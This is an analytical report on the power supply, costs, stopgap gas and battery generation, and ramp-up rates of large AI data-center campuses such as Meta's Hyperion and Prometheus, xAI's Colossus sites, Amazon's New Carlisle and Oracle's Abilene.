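Epoch AI estimates, however, that the first phase will hold 4,143,000 H100e, more than five times Prometheus's computing capacity in November 2026, with 2.4 times the IT power. The estimate assumes much newer chips. Epoch AI lists all 1,632 MW as coming online on one day, but Meta will almost certainly switch it on building by building, so the first power could come before January 2028 and the last megawatt well after it.

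### From $10 billion to $200 billion

Published figures for Hyperion's eventual size and cost vary widely, mostly because the project has grown. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Meta appeared to be expanding the site, and by March Meta had acquired another 1,400 acres. Meta has since committed more than $50 billion and plans 5 GW of IT capacity, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. The Next Web's *Meta’s $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana* puts the projected cost above $200 billion and says Meta is using $27 billion of off-balance-sheet financing.

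The highest figure is plausible as the cost of the full campus, including chips. Epoch AI estimates $61.8 billion for the first 1,632 MW, or about $38 million per megawatt. At that rate, 5 GW would cost $189 billion.

Epoch AI wrote that it had seen no concrete evidence that Meta would build the 5 GW at Holly Ridge alone, and it ranks Hyperion fourth among planned campuses based on the 1,632 MW. The purchase of more land and Entergy's plans for new power plants are evidence that Meta intends to build beyond the first phase, but not that it has started to.

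### Entergy's ten power plants

Entergy is expanding the grid for Hyperion in two rounds. In 2024 it asked the Louisiana Public Service Commission to approve three combined-cycle gas plants with a total capacity of 2,262 MW, and the commission approved them by four votes to one in August 2025. On March 27, 2026, Entergy and Meta announced an agreement for seven more plants. Fortune (2026) reported that the ten plants together would have a capacity of 7.5 GW and increase Louisiana's generating capacity by more than 30%. Meta also agreed to help pay for up to 2.5 GW of renewable power and batteries.

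The first three plants average 754 MW each, and the other seven would average about 750 MW. Any one of them could power all the tents at Prometheus. Their total output also fits a campus with 5 GW of computing, which would need 5.55 GW of supply at the ratio of 1.11 that Meta's engineers planned for elsewhere.

The same ratio explains the size of the grid connection. With 1,632 MW of IT power, the first phase would need about 1,812 MW, almost exactly the 1.8 GW that the regional grid operator, MISO, lists for the new substations. At a peak PUE of 1.2, it would need 1,958 MW, more than the connection could supply.

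The substations and the power plants won't be ready at the same time. Entergy originally scheduled two of the three plants to start in late 2028 and the third in late 2029. Epoch AI assumes all three will be complete when the first phase opens in January 2028, which looks too early by that schedule. It also assumes they will serve as backup, but utility plants of this type normally run for much of the year and supply the whole grid.

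If Meta opens the first phase in January 2028 and Entergy keeps to its schedule, existing power plants will have to supply the campus for most of a year. The regional grid may be able to do that for the first few buildings. Supplying 1.8 GW would be much harder, so Meta may have to add buildings at the pace of Entergy's plants or bring in temporary generation. Under current plans, though, Hyperion's grid connection would be ready 13 months before the first phase, whereas finished tents at Prometheus had to wait for electricity.

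### Who pays if Meta leaves

Entergy's first contract with Meta lasts 15 years, while a gas plant usually runs for 30 years or more. The Alliance for Affordable Energy, a Louisiana consumer group, and other opponents argued that ordinary customers could have to pay for the plants if Meta left when the contract ended or sooner. They also objected that all customers would share the cost of a transmission line, about $550 million.

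Entergy replied that Meta's payments would cover the cost of the new plants during the contract, and that minimum charges and termination payments protect other customers if Meta uses less power or leaves early. Meta says its agreements with Entergy will lower bills. It estimates that the agreements could save Louisiana customers $2 billion over 20 years, according to Baxtel.

Entergy's reply answers the risk of an early exit well, provided the termination payments are large enough. Outsiders can't check that, because much of the contract is confidential. The reply is less convincing about the years after the contract ends, when the plants might have half their working lives left. Other customers would then benefit from them only if the state needed the power. Meta's estimate of savings covers 20 years, five more than the first contract, so it seems to assume that Meta will stay or that the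 newer agreements last longer.

The seven additional plants increase the risk to Louisiana. If Meta left after Entergy had built all ten, the state would have to find a use for 7.5 GW. Fortune describes the March deal as an agreement to build and finance the new plants, which suggests that Meta will bear more of the cost from the start.

In Ohio, Williams bears most of the risk. If Meta doesn't renew after ten years, Williams will own 650 MW of gas plants with no connection to any other buyer. Governor Mike DeWine welcomed Socrates North partly because it would help protect consumers from higher costs, and building an off-grid plant for one customer keeps the construction cost out of household bills.

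## Stopgap power compared: what it can supply, what it costs and how long it lasts

A company can run an AI campus before the grid is ready by using gas turbines, gas engines, fuel cells or batteries, and it usually takes whichever it can get soonest. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) finds that suppliers who can promise a good delivery date tend to win orders, regardless of most other specifications, and attributes the mix of machines at Meta's Ohio gas plants to this.

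### The equipment

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and sends the hot exhaust through blades that turn a generator. The trailer-mounted turbines at Colossus 1 are industrial turbines, designed for use on the ground. They produce about 16 MW each and travel on ordinary trucks. Aeroderivative turbines, such as the 34 MW LM2500s at Abilene, are modified jet engines. They reach full output from a cold start in 5 to 10 minutes, compared with about 20 for an industrial turbine.

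Gas engines are smaller than turbines. High-speed models produce 3 to 5 MW and often come in containers or on trailers. Medium-speed models, which are similar to ship engines, produce 7 to 20 MW but can take ten months to install because they are heavy. Engines waste less fuel than turbines at partial load and lose less output in hot weather.

Bloom Energy, the main supplier of fuel cells for data centers, builds them as 325 kW units. In each unit, oxygen ions pass through a ceramic layer and combine with hydrogen from natural gas, a process that emits very little smog-forming pollution.

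| Equipment | Unit size | Delivery | Installation | Efficiency | Cost per kW | Cost per MWh over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial turbines, including trailer-mounted | 5–50 MW | 12–36 months new, under 12 used | Weeks for trailer units | 33–40% | $1,500–1,800 | Probably about $105 |
| Aeroderivative turbines | 30–60 MW | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks | 33–40% | $1,700–2,000 | $106 |
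| High-speed engines | 3–5 MW | 15–24 months | Weeks | 38–43% | $1,700–2,000 | $107 |
| Medium-speed engines | 7–20 MW | 15–24 months | Up to 10 months | 38–43% | $1,700–2,000 | $107 |
| Fuel cells | 325 kW | As little as 3 months | Weeks | 49–57% | $3,000–4,000 | $103–130 before maintenance |
| Batteries | 1–2 MW per container | About 6 months at Colossus 2 | Included in delivery | Return less than they take in | Depends on hours stored | Generate nothing |

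Most of the sizes, delivery times and capital costs come from Pandey and colleagues. Rabobank's *The sprint* (2026) assumes that the engines use 8,000 to 9,000 BTU of gas per kilowatt-hour. Their efficiency is calculated from that range and the 3,412 BTU in a kilowatt-hour. The turbine range is inferred from combined-cycle plants, which are over 60% efficient and get 50–80% more electricity from the same fuel than a turbine alone.

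The costs per megawatt-hour for engines and aeroderivatives are from Rabobank's *The marathon* (2026), which assumes gas at $3.50 per million BTU and compares them with an average industrial grid price of $86. The fuel-cell figure spreads the purchase price over five years at 85% use and adds the cost of gas, also at $3.50. Rabobank's earlier estimate for on-site gas power had a wider range, $100 to $165, because it assumed more expensive gas and 40–65% more generating capacity than the load needs.

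Battery prices at these campuses are hard to pin down, because xAI's known spending on Megapacks can't be matched to a number of megawatts.

### Waiting lists in 2026

The delivery times in the table are mostly from late 2025, and the market for turbines has tightened since. GE Vernova, the largest American manufacturer, had a backlog of 116 GW in July 2026 and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). The backlog was 83 GW at the end of 2025. Clearing the current backlog would take almost five years at the 24 GW a year the company plans to produce.

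*What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) counts 75 GW of firm equipment orders for on-site power at AI data centers, about 20 GW of it from the second quarter of 2026. A buyer who needs turbines sooner can take over another buyer's place in the queue. In the clearest public case, the buyer paid 16% more than the original price, or 46% more including all costs.

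Engines are easier to get, because utilities want fewer of them and manufacturers are expanding faster. INNIO, which makes Jenbacher engines, plans to expand production from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW a year in 2030. Developers are also buying very small engines. *ERock Will Supply Generators for 486-MW Texas Data Center Campus* (Proctor, December 2026) reports an order with Enchanted Rock, whose engines produce about 0.5 MW each. Supplying all 486 MW would take about 970 of them.

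Fuel cells have a shorter queue. Holbrook and colleagues track 3.8 GW of orders placed with Bloom, which expected to be able to make 2 GW of fuel cells a year by the end of 2026.

### A worked example: 300 MW

The example campus needs 300 MW of facility power, or about 214 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4. It needs enough machines to carry the load, plus spares for breakdowns and maintenance. For a 200 MW load, Pandey and colleagues calculated a fleet of either nine 30 MW turbines or 26 engines of 11 MW, which normally run at about 80% of their rating to reduce wear. The table scales those fleets up. For the 4.25 MW engines, it uses the 10–17% redundancy margin that Pandey and colleagues estimate at an OpenAI campus in Shackelford County, Texas. It assumes gas costs $4.25 per million BTU, the middle of the range Rabobank used in May 2026.

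| Equipment | Units to carry 300 MW | Units with spares | Gas per day (million cubic feet) | Fuel cost per day | Fuel cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.5 MW trailer-mounted turbines | 19 | 25 | 66 | $291,000 | $40 |
| 34 MW aeroderivative turbines | 9 | 12 | 66 | $291,000 | $40 |
| 11 MW engines | 28 | 39 | 59 | $260,000 | $36 |
| 4.25 MW engines | 71 | 78–83 | 59 | $260,000 | $36 |
| 325 kW fuel cells | 924 | Depends on design | 45 | $199,000 | $28 |

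The turbine rows use 9,500 BTU per kilowatt-hour, the engines 8,500 and the fuel cells 6,500, all with the campus at full load all day. The engine figure is close to what a real contract implies. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that 150 million cubic feet of gas a day can run about 750 MW of engines at a planned Texas campus, which works out to 60 million for 300 MW.

A company could buy fewer spares if its campus only trained models, because a training job can restart after an outage. xAI's margin of spare capacity at Colossus 2 was 8–17%. With that margin, the campus here would need 20 to 22 trailer-mounted turbines instead of 25.

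### How long the equipment lasts

Most of this equipment can run much longer than a stopgap needs to. In Rabobank's model, the cost of power from engines and aeroderivatives falls to the $80s per megawatt-hour by year nine, then jumps to about $100 around year ten, when the owner has to rebuild the fleet. Power from combined-cycle plants costs about the same as power from engines over five years but only about $55 per megawatt-hour over 15 years, so these plants are the better choice for a campus that will never get a full grid connection. Fuel-cell stacks wear out after five or six years. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* assumes that batteries need replacing after 13 years.

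A temporary permit or exemption can run out much sooner, as xAI's 12-month exemption in Mississippi did. Once the site is connected to the grid, the owner can keep the machines as backup or move them to another site. Some suppliers want customers to stay off the grid permanently. POWER Magazine argues against this because data-center companies have little experience buying fuel or running power plants efficiently.

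### Why training makes the power swing

The chips in a training job calculate and pause together, so their power use rises and falls sharply, and Microsoft has to smooth these swings at its Fairwater sites. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia engineers, reports that most of the swing happens 0.2 to 3 times per second. A Google chart reproduced by SemiAnalysis shows swings of about 15 MW in an AI data center, ten times the 1.5 MW in an ordinary cloud one. (SemiAnalysis calls this a 15-fold difference, which doesn't match these figures.) Serving finished models to users does not create similar patterns, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026).

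The timing of the swings matters as much as their size. Every mechanical or electrical system has resonant frequencies, at which small, repeated pushes build up into large movements. Long transmission lines resonate below one cycle per second and neighboring generators at about 1 to 2.5 cycles per second, both within the range of the training swings. The shafts of large turbines resonate at about 7 cycles per second and above. Faster fluctuations can reach those frequencies, and the repeated twisting can eventually crack the shafts.

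In January 2019, the output of a faulty gas-fired unit in Florida swung by about 200 MW, causing oscillations across the grid until operators shut the unit down. The oscillations did no serious damage, but Choukse and colleagues warn that a large training job could produce bigger power swings.

Generators also can't follow such fast changes. NVIDIA says they take one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. If the load on a modern turbine drops below about half its rating, its low-pollution burner stops working properly and emissions jump. An off-grid campus has only its own machines to steady the supply. At Colossus 1, the load fluctuated by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, and xAI installed its first 150 MW of Megapacks in response, according to Holbrook and colleagues.

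A battery absorbs the swings by charging when the chips pause and discharging when they start again, which keeps the load on the generators nearly steady. Choukse and colleagues prefer small batteries in each rack, which protect all the equipment between the rack and the power plant. They would add controls in the chips for the start and end of a job, when the changes in power are too large and rare to justify the extra storage.

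Chip controls alone have limits. In a simulation, keeping Nvidia's GB200 chips at 90% of their maximum power increased energy use by 10.5%. The chips' power could also still swing by 20% of the maximum, too much for a utility that allows a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW. Ardestani and colleagues found that Meta's smoothing program reduces performance by less than 3%, but it can use up to 800 W per chip on pointless calculations. Large site batteries are promising, but *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) describes controlling them well enough as an open problem.

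### Battery megawatts and megawatt-hours

A battery has two ratings. Its power, in megawatts, is how fast it can deliver electricity. Its stored energy, in megawatt-hours, determines how long it can keep going. Different jobs need very different amounts of each:

| Job | Power | Stored energy |
|---|---|---|
| Fill a 20 MW dip in supply for half a second | 20 MW | 0.003 MWh |
| Replace a failed 34 MW turbine for 10 minutes while a spare starts | 34 MW | 5.7 MWh |
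| Run the whole 300 MW campus for 4 hours | 300 MW | 1,200 MWh |

Smoothing takes very little energy each time, so a battery's power rating matters more than how much energy it stores. Running the campus for four hours would take five of the 60 MW packs that *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* uses in its model. Recharging them over 20 hours would then take 60 MW of generation beyond what the computers were using, plus some more for losses. Batteries can therefore reduce the number of spare turbines or the size of the grid connection a campus needs at peak times, but they can't replace its power plant.

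Liberty Energy, which supplies on-site power, says its data-center clients install on average half as much battery power as gas power. For the roughly 400 MW of turbines in the example, that would be 200 MW of batteries.

Fuel cells may need similar help. Pandey and colleagues reported Bloom's claim that its fuel cells need no extra equipment to handle load swings. But Holbrook and colleagues later found that they come with supercapacitors, which store a little energy and release it very quickly, and estimated about 2 MW of supercapacitors for every 3 MW of fuel cells.

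### What each campus ran on

| Campus | Supply before the full grid connection | Share of peak load | Duration | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Mobile gas engines and turbines, with up to 50 MW from the grid | About 74–87% | July 2024 – May 2025 as main supply | Two new substations; 12 turbines still on site in May 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | Trailer-mounted turbines and batteries | Nearly all | October 2025 – November 2026 | TVA connection of unconfirmed size; permanent turbines under construction |
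| New Carlisle | None known | 0% | – | On the grid from the start |
| Abilene | 200 MW substation, possibly with some of the gas plant | At most 31% from gas | Under three months in late 2025 | Second substation |
| Fayetteville and Mount Pleasant | None known | 0% | – | On the grid from the start |
| Prometheus | Grid for the halls, private gas plants for the tents | About 46% from gas by the November 2026 forecast | Since July 2026, on ten-year contracts | Nothing yet |
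| Hyperion | No known computing yet | – | – | Grid connection planned for December 2026 |

Only the two xAI campuses clearly depended on stopgap power to open. At the end of 2025, Pandey and colleagues wrote that every other major AI cluster ran on the grid. Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site generation to supply about 3 GW of American IT power by the end of 2026. Colossus 2 and the Prometheus tents would account for about half of that.

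### Did stopgap power make the sites faster?

*xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) notes that xAI took six months to build what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months at Abilene. This comparison is weak evidence that on-site turbines save time. The 200 MW counted at Colossus 2 was cooling capacity, not running computers. Abilene already had most of a 200 MW substation when Crusoe started on the buildings, so a lack of power can't explain much of the 15 months. xAI was faster mainly because it bought a finished warehouse.

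Stopgap power is better judged against what each campus could have run on the grid alone. At Colossus 1, it let xAI run its first 100,000 chips about eight months before the grid could have powered even most of them. Without it, Colossus 2 would have had almost no electricity for 13 months. At Abilene, the gas plant made little or no difference.

Prometheus is harder to judge. Meta's tents were delayed by the wait for on-site gas plants, but the grid might have been far slower. In late 2025, AEP Ohio said it couldn't reliably serve any of the 13 GW of new data-center load in its territory until the end of 2031, according to Rabobank. If the tents would otherwise have been in that queue, the first gas plant saved Meta about five years.

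Amazon's New Carlisle campus shows that a site doesn't need stopgap power if the local grid has room. It had 398 MW running by June 2025, four months before Colossus 2 had 239 MW, although Amazon had started a year earlier. Microsoft's two sites, Mount Pleasant and Fayetteville, took much longer to build. At Mount Pleasant, grid power was ready when the first building was, so turbines would not have helped. It isn't clear whether the grid caused any of the wait at Fayetteville.

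The comparison favors the grid somewhat, because companies built these campuses where they could get a grid connection. Pandey and colleagues say that companies secured power in 2022 and 2023, before the rush, for large data centers opening in 2024 and 2025. A company starting now would find fewer places where it could get a connection.

New gas plants may not be the fastest alternative either. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* assumes that new turbines take about four years to get and install, compared with two for solar panels with batteries. Once the cost of idle chips is included, solar and batteries are cheapest in 85% of American locations, or about 55% if the gas plant takes only three years. xAI avoided the wait for new turbines by renting existing ones. Solar also needs a lot of land. At 4.17 acres per megawatt, 300 MW of panels would cover about 1,250 acres,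 and a campus that also runs at night would need several times as many panels.

### What the saved months are worth

The same paper puts the cost of leaving a chip idle at $2.40 an hour, the market price for renting an H100. At that rate, leaving 100,000 chips idle costs about $175 million a month, while the gas to run them would cost about $4 million.

Some published estimates of these gains are too high. Tom's Hardware suggested that xAI could have earned $3 billion to $4 billion at Colossus 1 between July and November 2024, while it waited for a 150 MW substation. At the article's own rate of $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt a year, 150 MW would earn only about $0.5 billion to $0.6 billion in four months. The larger figure is what a full gigawatt would earn. (The substation also opened in May 2025, not November 2024.)

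At Colossus 2 the gain was much larger. The campus had an average of about 570 MW of IT power during the 13 months before the TVA connection, which could have earned $6.4 billion to $7.6 billion at the same rate. The gas would have cost about $220 million at 70% average draw. Even the $2.9 billion that SpaceX agreed to spend on turbines and related equipment is less than half of the potential revenue, and SpaceX will still own the equipment afterward. This estimate assumes that xAI would otherwise have left the chips idle, but it might have bought them later or installed them elsewhere.

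The extra cost is also small relative to revenue for an ordinary 300 MW campus. Paying $107 per megawatt-hour instead of $86 adds about $55 million a year at full load, while the campus could bring in $2.1 billion to $2.6 billion a year. Holbrook and colleagues make a stronger case by citing annual revenue of $100 billion per gigawatt from selling access to AI models, but that income goes to the model developer, which also has to pay for the chips and much else.

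Pollution is a more serious drawback, and it mostly affects the campus's neighbors. Even with good controls that hold nitrogen oxides to 0.1 grams per kilowatt-hour, a 300 MW plant running all year would emit about 290 tons of them, more than the 250 tons that normally trigger a full federal review. In Dallas and Houston, where the air already fails the ozone standard, the threshold is 25 tons.

Fuel cells pollute much less than turbines, but they don't remove the legal risk. Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico switched from turbines to fuel cells in April 2026, which cut its expected nitrogen oxide emissions by about 92%. The state supreme court still paused the project's permit proceedings in August.

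Stopgap power makes strong financial sense for the companies, even after fines and the cost of noise barriers, unless a court orders the turbines to shut down. But a calculation based on revenue leaves out the harm that noise and polluted air do to people nearby. Catalysts, quieter equipment and permits before startup would reduce that harm, though getting the permits can take up some of the months the company hoped to save.

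### Could rented turbines power many gigawatt sites?

Too few turbines are available to rent for many campuses to copy Colossus 2. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found that in September 2025, xAI's supplier Solaris owned about 600 MW of turbines, of which roughly 400 MW already served xAI. Solaris's order book was 1,700 MW. Colossus 2 had about 1.5 MW of turbines for each megawatt of IT power in June 2026, so at that ratio the entire order book would support little more than one campus with 1 GW of IT power. Solaris was itself renting equipment from other companies to meet demand.

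Buying new trailer-mounted turbines would not help much in the near term. Solar Turbines, the Caterpillar subsidiary that makes xAI's 16 MW units, produced about 600 MW a year from 2020 to 2024. Caterpillar plans to make 2.5 times as many turbines in 2030 as in 2024. If that means about 1,500 MW a year, it would supply one new gigawatt campus a year and leave nothing for other customers.

Engines, fuel cells and other turbines could support many more campuses. S&P Global expects American data centers to have 22 to 32 GW of on-site generation by 2030, according to Rabobank. At Colossus 2's ratio of on-site generation to IT power, that is enough for 15 to 21 campuses with a gigawatt of IT power each, though much of it will go to smaller sites. Enverus expects on-site generation to serve about 36% of the data-center capacity added from 2026 to 2030. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026)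 expect it to pass half of each year's additions by 2028.

Besides generating machines, a power plant needs transformers, switchgear, electricians and a large supply of gas. A campus with a gigawatt of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.4 would burn about 280 million cubic feet of gas a day if it ran on engines. Project Jupiter's pipeline was due in August 2026 but still had no approved route by then. Its builder now gives a date of February 2027, and Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May.

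## Ramp rates compared: months to 100, 500 and 1,000 megawatts

By the end of November 2026, only Colossus 2 and New Carlisle had more than 1,000 MW of IT power. Colossus 2 passed that level about 13 months after first power and New Carlisle after about 16. The table uses Epoch AI's latest dated estimates for each campus and counts months from first power.

| Campus | Construction start | First power | Months to 100 MW | Months to 500 MW | Months to 1,000 MW | Average added per month | Largest step |
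|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | April 2024 | July 22, 2024 | 1.4 | Not reached | Not reached | 28 MW | 139 MW |
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 19, 2025 | 0 | 7.9 | 13.4 | 75 MW | 456 MW |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | June 23, 2025 | 0 | 6.0 | 15.9 | 40 MW | 398 MW |
| Abilene | May 2024 | September 26, 2025 | 0 | 11.5 | Not reached | 55 MW | 206 MW |
| Fayetteville | April 2023 | October 14, 2025 | 0 | 8.0 | Not reached | 39 MW | 321 MW |
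| Mount Pleasant | July 2023 | April 16, 2026 | 0 | Not reached | Not reached | None yet | 369 MW |
| Prometheus | April 2022 | October 14, 2025 | 3.2 | 13.5 (forecast) | Not reached | 44 MW | 292 MW |
| Hyperion | December 2024 | None known | – | – | – | – | – |

A zero means the first recorded block was already larger than 100 MW. The monthly average measures growth after opening, from first power to the latest step, so it excludes the first block. The "largest step" column includes that block.

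New Carlisle reached 500 MW sooner after first power than Colossus 2, but only because Amazon opened it with 398 MW. The 500 MW threshold also exaggerates the difference, because Colossus 2 had 490 MW after 5.6 months and the 10 MW shortfall is far smaller than the error in the estimate.

### The Colossus 2 calculation

The satellite image of September 8, 2025, shows Colossus 2 with chillers but no working power plant. On November 30, 2026, 448 days later, it had an estimated 1,246 MW of IT power.

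448 days ÷ 30.4 days per month = 14.7 months

1,246 MW ÷ 14.7 months = 85 MW a month

Starting the count at the end of September instead gives 14.0 months and 89 MW a month, so 85–90 MW is a fair summary. Other starting points give quite different answers:

| Counting from | Months | Capacity added | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 (land clearing) | 21.0 | 1,246 MW | 59 MW a month |
| September 8, 2025 (last image before first power) | 14.7 | 1,246 MW | 85 MW a month |
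| October 19, 2025, with the first cluster | 13.4 | 1,246 MW | 93 MW a month |
| October 19, 2025, without the first cluster | 13.4 | 1,007 MW | 75 MW a month |

The main table uses the last of these because it treats every campus the same way. Counting from the day the first cluster opened would show xAI reaching 239 MW in zero months.

The rate also depends on the end date, because the start date of the last 300 MW is unknown. If the count stops at the well-documented 946 MW on June 15, the rate since September 8 is 103 MW a month.

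Knuhtsen and colleagues say Colossus 2 added nearly two Abilenes, or 2 GW, in just under a year. Epoch AI's estimates put the increase at 1,007 MW of IT power, or 1.2 Abilenes, in the year to November 30. The higher figure probably includes buildings still under construction.

### How far apart the rates really are

Besides the factor-of-1.4 error in its IT power estimates, Epoch AI allows for errors in its dates: three months either way for the record-setting campuses in its analysis of computing capacity, and six months in its later analysis of power. The ranges below apply the power error and a three-month error separately:

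| Campus | Best estimate (MW a month) | If IT power is off by a factor of 1.4 | If the ramp took three months more or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 75 | 54–105 | 61–97 |
| Abilene | 55 | 39–77 | 45–71 |
| Prometheus | 44 | 32–62 | 36–57 |
| New Carlisle | 40 | 29–56 | 34–50 |
| Fayetteville | 39 | 28–55 | 29–63 |
| Colossus 1 | 28 | 20–40 | 23–38 |

Colossus 2 probably ramped up fastest. If only the uncertainty in dates is counted, its range overlaps Abilene's only between 61 and 71 MW a month. Errors in the power estimates matter less at these two sites because SpaceX and Oracle have disclosed chip counts or megawatts. New Carlisle, Fayetteville and Prometheus are too close to rank. A six-month error in the dates would widen Fayetteville's range to 23–159 MW a month, which is too wide to be useful.

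Colossus 1 ranks last partly because xAI filled the building so quickly that most of the year used to calculate the average came after the initial rapid growth.

Revisions can change these figures by as much as the error ranges suggest. Epoch AI's September data put Prometheus at 562 MW on August 1, 2026, which would mean it took 9.6 months to reach 500 MW. The October version gives 13.5 months, which depends on a forecast that eight tents would start by November 30. Abilene's figure fell from 13.2 months to 11.5 after Oracle reported six finished buildings.

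### Counting from the start of construction

The order changes when the clock starts at land clearing, or at the first road work in the case of Colossus 1:

| Campus | Months to first power | Months to 500 MW | Months to 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 2.9 | – | – |
| Colossus 2 | 7.7 | 15.5 | 21.0 |
| Abilene | 15.9 | 27.3 | – |
| New Carlisle | 16.4 | 22.4 | 32.3 |
| Fayetteville | 30.2 | 38.2 | – |
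| Mount Pleasant | 33.1 | – | – |
| Prometheus | 42.0 | 55.6 (forecast) | – |

xAI gained most of its lead before it switched anything on. Colossus 2 took 11 months less than New Carlisle to get from cleared land to 1,000 MW, and nearly nine of those months came before first power.

That lead depends on the start date, though. By the dates in DataCenterNews, which start seven months after the first land clearing, Amazon took slightly less time to reach 398 MW than xAI took to reach 239 MW. This count excludes Amazon's early site work, but xAI's similarly excludes the time someone else spent building the Tulane Road warehouse.

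The Prometheus figures are the most misleading, because Meta began building its first two halls long before it announced a gigawatt cluster. Measured from June 2025, when crews began work on the northern tents, the campus took about four and a half months to reach first power and 18 months to reach 500 MW. Counting from that date makes the ramp look too fast, because the first halls were already well advanced.

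### Why capacity arrives in steps

A campus can run only as much computing as its scarcest input allows. Its running IT power is roughly the smallest of three amounts:

- the IT power that its finished, cooled halls can hold
- the IT power of the chips installed in them
- its power supply divided by the peak PUE

At Abilene in late March 2026, four buildings with room for 412 MW looked finished, and the substations could support about 857 MW of IT power. But Oracle had delivered few chips beyond those for the first two buildings, so Epoch AI counted only 206 MW. At Prometheus in May, five tents with room for about 128 MW were standing, but the power plant beside them was unfinished. Adding buildings, power or chips makes no difference while a campus is short of one of the others, but a whole block can start once the missing part arrives.

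The size of a campus's buildings determines how much power it adds at a time. The smallest useful addition is about 26 MW at Prometheus, 57 MW at New Carlisle and 103 MW at Abilene. Microsoft's Fairwater design adds more than 300 MW at a time.

Chips arrive more evenly. In the summer of 2026, Oracle delivered about 44,000 a month at Abilene, enough to use about 90 MW of IT power a month and fill one building every five weeks. Power can arrive in small increments or large blocks. Most of xAI's turbines supplied 16 to 35 MW each, while Abilene's large substation added a gigawatt within three months.

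The records also make growth look more abrupt than it was. The database behind the estimates had 576 dated entries for 96 sites, an average of six each. Operators may switch on racks every day, but a campus's recorded capacity changes only when an image, a filing or an assumption provides a new date. The largest steps in the main table are therefore jumps between two entries, and xAI almost certainly took more than a day to turn on the 456 MW recorded as a single step.

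### The first gigawatt: forecasts and results

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that five campuses would pass 1 GW of facility power in 2026. So that the results can be compared with the forecasts, the table lists facility power, calculated as IT power multiplied by a peak PUE of 1.2 for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, and 1.4 for xAI and Oracle.

| Campus | Forecast for 1 GW | Facility power, end of November 2026 | Estimated date of 1 GW | Delay |
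|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1,244 MW | March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 1,744 MW | April – June 2026 | 2–4 months |
| Fayetteville | March 2026 ("borderline") | 763 MW | Not reached | At least 8 months |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 811 MW (forecast) | Not reached; July 2027 projected | 14 months, if the projection holds |
| Abilene | July 2026 | 1,154 MW | November 2026 | About 4 months |

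Three of the five campuses reached 1,000 MW by the end of November. The result for Abilene depends on the assumed peak PUE, the ratio of total facility power to IT power. Its eight buildings would need 989 MW at a PUE of 1.2, but 1.4 is the better assumption because it matches the facility power in Epoch AI's records for the site. At 1.4, seven buildings would be enough to pass 1,000 MW, so the date Abilene crossed that threshold doesn't depend on when the eighth opened.

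Fayetteville and Prometheus fall short of a gigawatt at any reasonable ratio. Even at 1.4, Fayetteville would need 890 MW and Prometheus 946 MW. Prometheus might reach a gigawatt before July 2027, because at that ratio the next rented hall, due in January, would be enough. Microsoft is not known to be taking any more buildings at Fayetteville, so that campus may never reach a gigawatt unless Microsoft also leases the two that QTS is building.

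All five forecasts were too early. One likely reason is that Epoch AI defines the milestone as the earliest point at which it expects a site to reach the threshold, which leaves little room for a late transformer or a slow chip delivery. The misses at New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene are still within the six-month error that Epoch AI allows for its dates. If forecasts were equally likely to be too early or too late, and the misses were independent, all five would be too early one time in 32. The misses weren't fully independent, though, because the builders were competing for much of the same equipment.

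The forecast for Prometheus failed partly because Epoch AI had counted five older Meta data centers that it later removed from its count. The campus was therefore smaller than the forecasters thought, as well as slower to ramp up.

Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI expected the first phase at Mount Pleasant in March 2026, and Microsoft was starting up equipment there that month. The expected completion of the campus, however, has since moved from September 2027 to May 2028. Epoch AI also predicted that Colossus 2 would have the computing capacity of 1.4 million H100s in 2026, and its latest estimate is 1,475,000. SemiAnalysis was more optimistic about the timing. In September 2025, Bisnow reported SemiAnalysis's view that Colossus 2 could go from 200 MW to a gigawatt in three months, which would have meant December.

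A campus also needs more than a gigawatt of capacity to draw a gigawatt on average. At 60–80% of capacity, Colossus 2 would average 1,046 to 1,395 MW, New Carlisle 746 to 995 MW and Abilene 692 to 923 MW. Colossus 2 is probably the only one of these campuses averaging a gigawatt. It could have reached that level as early as June, when its average would have been 795 to 1,060 MW, but it is much more likely to have reached it with its latest expansion.

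### Which campus was the largest, and when

The record for IT power passed back and forth between Amazon and xAI from 2025 on, while Microsoft briefly held the record for computing capacity. The table combines Epoch AI's lists of power records and computing records with its later estimates for each campus:

| Date | Largest by IT power | Largest by computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion, 237 MW | Google Papillion, 80,000 H100e |
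| September 2, 2024 | No change | Colossus 1, 100,000 H100e |
| February 17, 2025 | Colossus 1, 278 MW | Colossus 1, 200,000 H100e |
| June 23, 2025 | New Carlisle, 398 MW | New Carlisle, 300,000 H100e |
| October 14, 2025 | No change | Fayetteville, 388,000 H100e |
| December 23, 2025 | New Carlisle, 626 MW | New Carlisle, 471,000 H100e |
| March 23, 2026 | New Carlisle, 910 MW | New Carlisle, 686,000 H100e |
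| June 14, 2026 | No change | Fayetteville, 769,000 H100e |
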